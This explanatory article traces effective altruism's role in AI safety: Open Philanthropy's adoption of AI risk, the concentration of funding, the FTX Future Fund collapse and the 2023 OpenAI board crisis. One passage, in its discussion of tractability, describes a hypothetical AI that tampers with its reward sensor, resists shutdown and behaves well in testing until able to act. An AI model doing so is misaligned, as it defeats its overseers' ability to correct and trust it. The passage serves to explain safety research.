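# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety

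## What effective altruism is and how it reached AI safety

Effective altruism is a movement, and a set of organisations, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and try to act on the answer. It got its name in Oxford in 2011 and at first dealt mainly with charity for the world's poorest people. Since the mid-2010s its donors have also funded most of the philanthropic work on AI safety. This research and policy field grew up around preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, though some scholars use the term more widely. Effective altruists took up this concern slowly, and with some resistance, from people who had already been arguing about it for years.

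### The ideas

Effective altruism has no official definition, but the closest to one is largely the work of William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) divides it into an intellectual project, which is to find out through evidence and careful reasoning how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project, which is to use the findings to improve the world. The paper tentatively defines "the good" as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally.

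The definition does not require anyone to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted it to leave out any mention of sacrifice, so "the most good" concerns how well people use the resources they have set aside, not how much they set aside. The definition also does not name a cause, so someone who accepts it can conclude that the best use of a spare thousand pounds is malaria nets, campaigns against battery cages, or research on AI. MacAskill credits the movement with results in all three areas in 2016 alone. He lists nets that protected 6.5 million children, 360 million hens spared from cages and, without a figure, a push to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

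Longtermism is usually what leads people from malaria nets to AI. In an interview, Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill defined it as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". A stronger version replaces "a" with "the". The usual argument for longtermism makes three claims: people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now, there may be enormously many of them, and what we do today can predictably change how their lives go. The third claim is the hardest to support, because few present actions have effects that anyone could trace even a century ahead. Preventing human extinction looks like an exception, so longtermists give it unusual weight. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, after the movement's largest funder had already taken up AI.

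The term "existential risk" is older than "longtermism". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes both extinction and a world in which people survive but can never recover or develop further. People can fear such a disaster without being longtermists, since a high enough chance of extinction this century threatens people already living.

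### Worry about AI before the movement

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines and far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a short entry, "Badly programmed superintelligence", in which a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He roughly ranked this fourth among the ways humanity might die out suddenly, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

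Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, had by then co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that nothing guarantees that a very powerful AI system would be "friendly", meaning that its objectives would match human values. The difficulty of giving it such objectives later became known as the "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky's circle was already applying this concern to charity. In January 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, wrote an entry titled "EffectiveAltruism", arguing that working towards a good outcome from smarter-than-human machines was better than giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation. Probably no one in Oxford had this page in mind eight years later, but it shows that the argument for working on AI safety predates the movement that later funded it.

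The movement itself grew from two other places. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in finance and, with $300,000 from former coworkers, started GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those that do the most per dollar. In Oxford in 2009, the philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income for life. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, followed in 2011. The two Oxford groups needed a shared legal entity, and by MacAskill's account, seventeen people chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" by vote on 3 December 2011. They meant the name for paperwork and had no plan to name a movement. The Centre later ran the movement's conferences and online forum. One of the seventeen voters, Nick Beckstead, later worked on AI grants.

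Karnofsky first heard the AI argument in the year he started GiveWell, as he recounts in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). The people who told him about it, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, read the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong, where Yudkowsky and others wrote about how to reason well. Karnofsky found these readers fascinating but did not believe them. He calls them "pre-effective-altruists" because the term "effective altruism" did not yet exist and altruism did not seem to him to be their main interest.

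### A sceptic with a foundation behind him

Karnofsky's opinion came to matter because, a few years later, he met Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. In 2011 the couple set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away the vast majority of their wealth. In *Our Story*, they recall that most advisers told them to follow their passions, which did not get them very far, and that a conversation with Karnofsky about iodine was the turning point. Iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability, and adding iodine to salt prevents it cheaply. They wondered how many other problems had such cheap solutions.

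The meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project to look for giving opportunities in any field. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Coefficient Giving's staff investigate causes and recommend grants. Karnofsky led that staff for years and designed its process to give great weight to a few individuals' judgement, so a change in his views could redirect a great deal of money.

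In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute. He objected partly on technical grounds, suspecting that advanced AI would take the form of a "tool", which works out an answer and shows it to a person, rather than an "agent", which acts in the world to reach a goal. A tool seemed far less dangerous. In his memoir he gives more weight to a social reason, that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He took this to mean that the experts had good counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. He also rejected a defence he often heard from the institute's supporters, that with so much at stake a donor should prefer it to every other charity, however small its chance of success.

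Karnofsky gave up the inference about experts in stages. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in machine learning and came to think that their colleagues mostly either had never considered the question or feared looking unserious if they did. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it received a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and none of the researchers who criticised the book used the distinction between tools and agents. The rise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, also made agents look easier to build than Karnofsky had assumed.

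### Puerto Rico and Mountain View

Open Philanthropy had begun a first look at AI risk in January 2014 but paused it after learning that the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run nonprofit, was planning a conference, which took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, was one of its co-founders and had given a keynote at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. In an open letter that followed the conference, a wide range of researchers called for work on keeping AI beneficial, and Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. Tallinn later funded AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process that began in 2019 and that Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.

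Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update", but its staff's March 2015 ranking of global catastrophic risks put biosecurity first and AI in the next group, beside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. This was partly because they could not tell how much more funding AI safety could use after Musk's gift. The institute's call for proposals drew nearly 300 applicants, and the $6 million on offer could not fund all the good ones, so Open Philanthropy soon added $1,186,000. The combined money went to 37 projects. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the first round as a technical adviser.

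That August the movement held the largest of its three Effective Altruism Global conferences of the year at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. Musk and Russell spoke, and a panel on existential risk from AI was one of the main events. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended, liked parts of the conference but worried that AI risk was crowding out global poverty.

### How the funder applied its test to AI

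Open Philanthropy chooses causes before it chooses grants, and its *Cause Selection* sets out three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, particularly other large philanthropists. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to bring about progress. The reasoning is that an extra dollar should go furthest where the problem is large, where others have not already paid for the obvious improvements, and where money can make a difference. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, useful where a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error. AI was plainly such a case, because charity evaluators can estimate what it costs to save a life with malaria nets but had nothing comparable to count for AI.

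In May 2016 Karnofsky publicly assessed "transformative AI" against the three criteria. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines the term as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of it within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, with only moderate confidence, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He saw two main dangers, that people would misuse such systems and that the systems would pursue badly specified goals. He did not think a catastrophic accident likely. He based the case for importance on expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. He thought the stakes were so far above those of any American policy issue on his list that AI still came out ahead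 after a discount for the 90 per cent chance that nothing transformative would happen by 2036. He gave lower priority to job losses and inequality because they would probably come gradually, would do less extreme damage and already had more people working on them.

When Karnofsky assessed how neglected the problem was, he found plenty of money going into AI and very little into reducing its risks. A few small organisations worked on the problem, and they had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

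Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work done now on methods that nobody would use by then could easily be futile. He changed his mind because this argument is much weaker if one cares most about the scenario in which the technology arrives within twenty years, and because he had come across technical problems that researchers could already start on. For example, a system that learns to maximise a score in a video game can only play well, but a more capable system acting in the world could tamper with the sensor that reports its score and then resist anyone trying to shut it down. It might behave perfectly in testing until it had the means to do this. Karnofsky also thought that even if the early research proved useless, funding it would increase the number of people who understood the subject.

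It is unclear how thoroughly Karnofsky had tested these views against outsiders. He and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They sought out sceptics but met fewer strong ones than they expected. A few prominent researchers whom they believed to be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably underrepresented sceptics. Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations, because his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. He also worried that publicity about the risks would bring premature regulation, and that AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves.

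Karnofsky went ahead, at first committing more staff time than money. Open Philanthropy assigned Daniel Dewey to AI full-time, and Beckstead and Karnofsky also spent large shares of their time on it. By September, Karnofsky (2016) was describing himself in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* as a former sceptic who now advocated both work on AI risk and effective altruist organisations. The following year, Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, a decision critics still fault.

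### Members, grantees and people who share the worry

Discussions of effective altruism and AI often treat three groups as one: people who identify with the movement, organisations that take its donors' money, and people who share only its worry about AI.

The movement keeps no membership roll, so who counts as an effective altruist depends mostly on what people say about themselves. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he identified as part of the community, and 80,000 Hours (2018) introduced him as one of the most significant figures in its development. Other cases are less clear. MacAskill's list of those who backed his definition of effective altruism included the Future of Life Institute as an organisation, while Nate Soares of MIRI had endorsed it only in a personal capacity. Many effective altruists give a tenth of their income to malaria charities and have no particular interest in AI.

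A grant is weaker evidence of belief, because a researcher could receive one without agreeing with effective altruism or even having heard of it. The 37 projects funded in 2015 included one by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and one by Heather Roff on human control of autonomous weapons. An expert panel chose the projects, and Open Philanthropy valued the programme because it was the first to seek out mainstream academics.

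People can worry about AI risk without belonging to the effective altruism movement or having financial ties to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried before the movement existed. Many signatories of the Puerto Rico letter committed themselves to rather little, and Karnofsky cautioned that the letter did not clearly endorse the arguments of *Superintelligence*. Russell shows how the groups overlap. He accepted that value alignment was a real problem, spoke at the movement's conference and led one of the 37 projects, but none of this makes him an effective altruist.

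The overlap between effective altruism and AI safety was greatest in 2016, at least among organisations. Karnofsky noted that most of the few groups devoted to reducing AI risk had ties to the effective altruism community. Most of the university researchers he hoped to recruit had no such ties.

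## Who pays for AI safety and how concentrated the money is

When Karnofsky looked for other large private funders of AI safety in 2016, he found almost none. There are now at least thirteen funds, though one still gives more than the other twelve combined. The fullest recent list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which is partly for people looking for grants. Manifund is itself a small funder, a website where people post projects and donors choose among them. The figures below are as of 1 November 2026, and many are estimates. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

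| Fund | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
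| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |

Coefficient Giving finds few of its grantees through applications. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 of Coefficient Giving's 217 staff work on AI. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but also runs its own funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and spends it in Europe and Asia, including China. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funds academic research. Safety is a minor part of its AI programme.

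SFF and Lightcone Commons leave much of the choice of grants to panels. Twelve part-time recommenders advised SFF's two funders in 2026, and about forty other people each had a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quicker grants. Tallinn's own priorities for the money include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar process with fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

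The smaller funds mostly give money quickly or support people whom a large foundation would not have time to assess. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, runs AISTOF with about one full-time post and looks for urgent gaps. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000, compared with an average of about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, often to individuals. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund the following month with €50 million to spend over three to seven years.

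### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, publishes its own totals, which do not match Manifund's. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (spending meant to bring people into the field, for example through courses and fellowships). Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

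Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of the grants Coefficient Giving lists publicly under two funds: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so some of the $85.0 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's $351 million covers a portfolio whose description does not mention AI policy, which may explain more of the gap between the two figures.

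The public list is also incomplete. As Manifund points out, $351 million is already more than the list shows for the entire Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and some of the biggest grants of 2026 are missing. Its figures also change: in the second half of September 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. A reader of Jacco's tally on the Effective Altruism Forum had earlier warned that the list might lack up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's series is better for measuring growth because it applies one description to all three years. Manifund's wider count is probably fairer for comparing funds, since the other funds' totals include policy work.

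The growth in 2026 comes partly from much bigger grants. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It works on "AI control", meaning safeguards that still hold if a model tries to get round them. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than double the support it received over the previous four.

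The Resolution grant gave one new organisation more money than either Coefficient Giving's technical safety team or the other twelve funds in Manifund's table combined gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving's team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants that year, up from $46 million in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The other twelve funds together also gave about $157 million in 2025.

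These amounts are commitments, and the grantees will spend much of the money after 2026.

### Working out the concentration

The 2025 column of the table totals about $566 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that, or 72 per cent, followed by Longview with 11 per cent, SFF with 6 per cent and Macroscopic with 5 per cent. No other fund reaches 3 per cent.

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated funding is by adding up the squares of all the funders' shares, which gives large shares extra weight. A field with a single funder scores 1, and a field with many small ones scores close to 0. The index for 2025 is about 0.54, almost all of it from Coefficient Giving, whose 72.2% share contributes about 0.52. Longview adds 0.011, SFF 0.004, Macroscopic 0.003 and everyone else about 0.001. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce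 the same score, here a little under two.

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54 per cent even though its giving more than doubles, because Manifund expects the other funders' total to grow faster. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.33, about the same as if three funders gave equal amounts. Coefficient Giving accounts for 0.292 of that, the OpenAI Foundation for 0.018, Longview for 0.012, Macroscopic and Astralis for 0.003 each, and the rest for about 0.002 in total.

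These results can be tested by changing the inputs. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's own total can replace Manifund's. For 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the figure most obviously open to doubt. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, but by November it had not published a list of them, and the programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people.

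| Calculation | Total ($ million) | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 566 | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's own $351 million | 508 | 69% | 0.50 |
| 2026, Manifund's estimates | 1,852 | 54% | 0.33 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 1,602 | 62% | 0.42 |

The finding for 2025 barely changes. The fall in 2026 is less certain because close to half of it depends on one new funder whose grants outsiders cannot yet inspect.

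Other figures for 2026 are also uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised about $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million. Even the biggest funder could not predict its 2026 giving. It warned in the March letter that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", but six months later that giving was on course to nearly triple.

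Some gifts appear in the table twice. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. AISTOF gives partly through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund judges that this double counting does not change the overall pattern, and the known cases are small beside a total of $566 million or $1.85 billion. The table also omits some funding, which makes the total too low. The 2025 column has no figure for Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, and the table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7.08 million in grants for 2025. Even if all the Astralis money fell in that year, adding both would lower Coefficient Giving's share only to about 68 per cent.

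A bigger problem is that the calculation counts funds rather than the donors behind them. SFF's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The total nearly doubled in a year because of Moskovitz's money, while Tallinn's contribution hardly changed. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone Commons round.

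Coefficient Giving no longer depends only on Moskovitz and Tuna. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI grants had the same mix of donors, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 58 per cent of the 2025 total in Manifund's table and will supply about 45 per cent in 2026, with the gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons included. If all of Coefficient Giving's AI money were theirs, the shares would be 72 and 56 per cent. The true shares are probably in between.

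The donor's share of funding is the right measure of how exposed the field is if that donor loses money or interest, while the fund's share is a better measure of who picks the projects. The fund's share may still be too low, because Coefficient Giving's staff also advise more than twenty individual donors on AI safety, according to *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), and some of those donors' money may reach grantees without passing through its accounts. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in the same post that it and Good Ventures make up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and asks for other funders to correct its and Good Ventures' blind spots. Many leading grantees want no single source to supply more than half their budget, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

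Estimates of total funding also differ, which makes the 72 per cent figure less certain. The post estimates that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI in 2024, roughly what Manifund's table shows for 2025, even though Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments between the two years. The post's estimate must either use a broader definition of AI safety funding or be very rough. Under a broader definition, Coefficient Giving's $168 million would have been between a fifth and two-fifths of the 2024 total. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, describes its totals for funders that do not report their giving as best guesses, and says that AI did most of the sorting by cause.

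### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it.

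The FTX Future Fund grew quickly. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to ABI (2023), an American bankruptcy institute that summarised a Reuters investigation. Much of the speed came from "regranting", in which the fund gave more than a hundred people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and usually checked their choices within 72 hours. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported that by the start of September staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors over $50 million. The outlet is not a strong source, and the two sums may overlap.

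About $20 million of the $132 million went to 76 AI projects, less than the $34 million for effective altruism itself or the $30 million for biological risks. Some of the largest gifts went to organisations close to the fund. Fortune (2022) listed $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, which named MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Beckstead and the rest of the team had just resigned. In their letter, quoted in another Fortune (2022) report, they expressed regret about "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". It is unclear how much of the promised $210 million had reached grantees by then. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

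Some grantees had hired people or started projects expecting money that would never come. Others had received their money but might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to reclaim certain past payments, a process called clawback. Clawback is easy for payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy and possible for those up to two years old. ABI counted at least twenty researchers at leading universities with grants of over $100,000 each. Reuters described some researchers who were short of promised funds and others who were trying to repay before anyone ordered them to.

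The estate had a strong case for asking for the grants back. The FTX Examiner (2024), an independent investigator appointed by the bankruptcy court, cites evidence that some of the grants came from bank accounts in which FTX had mixed customers' money with its own. Lawyers for the estate contacted more than 300 nonprofits that had received over $200 million from the FTX group. By spring 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 of them without going to court. Both sums cover all of the group's charity, and the share for AI safety can't be worked out from them.

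Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, paid back $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its statement *EV updates*. The $70 million probably includes this repayment, which equals more than a third of it. Part of the repayment came from other donors, who had agreed to that use. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, since the affair had made the drawbacks of keeping them in one legal structure much clearer.

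Smaller recipients had less predictable experiences. The estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest gifts were not worth the cost of pursuing, yet a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment. One grantee, whose story appears in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, got a single email, took it for a scam and heard nothing more. In October 2023, FTX's new managers went to court for information about the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, which made most remaining recipients safe unless the estate had already sued them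 or they had agreed to extend the deadline. Until then, a careful organisation had to keep money in reserve that it could otherwise have spent on research.

Open Philanthropy could not simply fill the gap. Its own resources had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, so the field's two biggest sources of money shrank together. It paused most new grants in its longtermist programmes, including AI, raised its standard for future ones, and invited applications from grantees left without funding. It eventually gave $753,162 to individuals who needed to change career plans. That figure excludes grants to affected organisations, so the total support is hard to establish.

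AI safety probably lost tens of millions of dollars directly. It lost more in expected funding, because a donor who had talked of giving up to $1 billion a year was lost within a week. Total funding recovered, but afterward the field relied even more on Moskovitz and Tuna.

### What companies and governments spend

Manifund's table covers grants from charitable funds, but AI companies and governments also pay for safety work. The funding they announce is hard to compare with philanthropy. For example, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but its Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose many backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. Nobody has published each backer's share, so it is unclear how much comes from the state, companies and charity. The whole fund is much smaller than Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood.

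AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Manifund gives no overall budget for the programme. Besides awards like these, governments pay for staff and computers at public institutes.

The biggest company gift on Manifund's list is computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers in October 2026 for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued the gift at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but providing its own computing power may cost it much less. Cash gifts have been smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers,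 has promised $5 million.

Companies may spend far more than all of this on their own safety teams, but that spending does not appear in grant lists. Coefficient Giving complains in its 2025 letter that people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. To illustrate the scale, a hypothetical team of 157 people paid $1 million a year each would cost as much, before counting computing power, as all the funds in the table except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. A reliable total would require the companies' accounts and an agreed rule for what counts as safety, since training a model to follow its instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Coefficient Giving's 72 per cent is a share of philanthropic grants only, and its share of all spending on AI safety is certainly lower, by an unknown amount.

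## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. Some investors and journalists blamed effective altruism, because two of those directors had held posts in its organisations. The directors have said they dismissed Altman because they could not trust what he told them, and much of the evidence that came out in court in 2026 supports their account. The movement's ideas may still have affected how they acted on that distrust.

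### A charity in charge of a company

The board could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval because OpenAI was a charity that controlled a company. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The board later decided that gifts and grants would not cover the cost of this mission, and in 2019 it created a for-profit partnership in which investors and employees could hold stakes.

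*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the charity kept control. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP, which had the legal power to run the partnership as its general partner. OpenAI GP also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole group, no matter how much of the profit others stood to receive.

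Investors had accepted a cap on their returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit, and signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit. In one of these, OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, according to Fortune (2023). Employees had no vote either. The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, so a decision that cost shareholders billions would not in itself have breached that duty.

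Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove a colleague by written consent, without a meeting or any warning. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five. Three of them then left: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, a technology executive close to Elon Musk; and former congressman Will Hurd. OpenAI had not replaced them by November. Of the six who remained, Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

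The board now had six members, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote themselves out, so the other four directors would all have to vote for a removal.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his sworn testimony in October 2025 for a lawsuit that Musk had brought. He had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

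OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but investors now hold ordinary shares.

### Five days in November

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman testified he answered, "this is a terrible way to execute it", and that the directors said it was too late to stop. Sutskever then told Brockman, who lost his board seat but could keep his job. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example.

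The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, learned of the decision one minute before the public did. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

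On Saturday, investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors agreed in principle to do so and to resign, but let a deadline for it pass. They were also considering a merger with Anthropic, a competitor that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela had founded in 2021 with several former colleagues after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a merger proposal under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The Amodeis then joined a call with the board, where Anthropic's side expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the idea went no further.

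Sutskever and Toner gave different accounts of how the directors felt about the merger. Sutskever said he had been "very unhappy" about it and remembered the others as much more supportive, Toner most of all. When his deposition became public, Toner replied in a post, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. In her testimony, she confirmed that the board had discussed a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, quote her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Toner could have thought the option worth considering without supporting it.

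Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the directors had put in charge two days earlier, wanted to rehire both men. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. At around 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask which way things were going. "Directionally very bad," she replied, in messages that The Verge (2026) published. She told him that the directors were convinced of their decision and had explained their reasons to her.

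The board's position collapsed later on Monday. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and was ready to hire their colleagues too. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the removal. He said at the trial that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

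The letter was a sign of loyalty to Altman, but the staff also had money at stake. His removal put at risk a share sale that OpenAI had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. Aprill and her co-authors remark that the protest might have meant more if the employees had not stood to profit. Microsoft had its own reasons for making the offer. Nadella testified that he had feared Altman and Brockman would found a new competitor and had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology".

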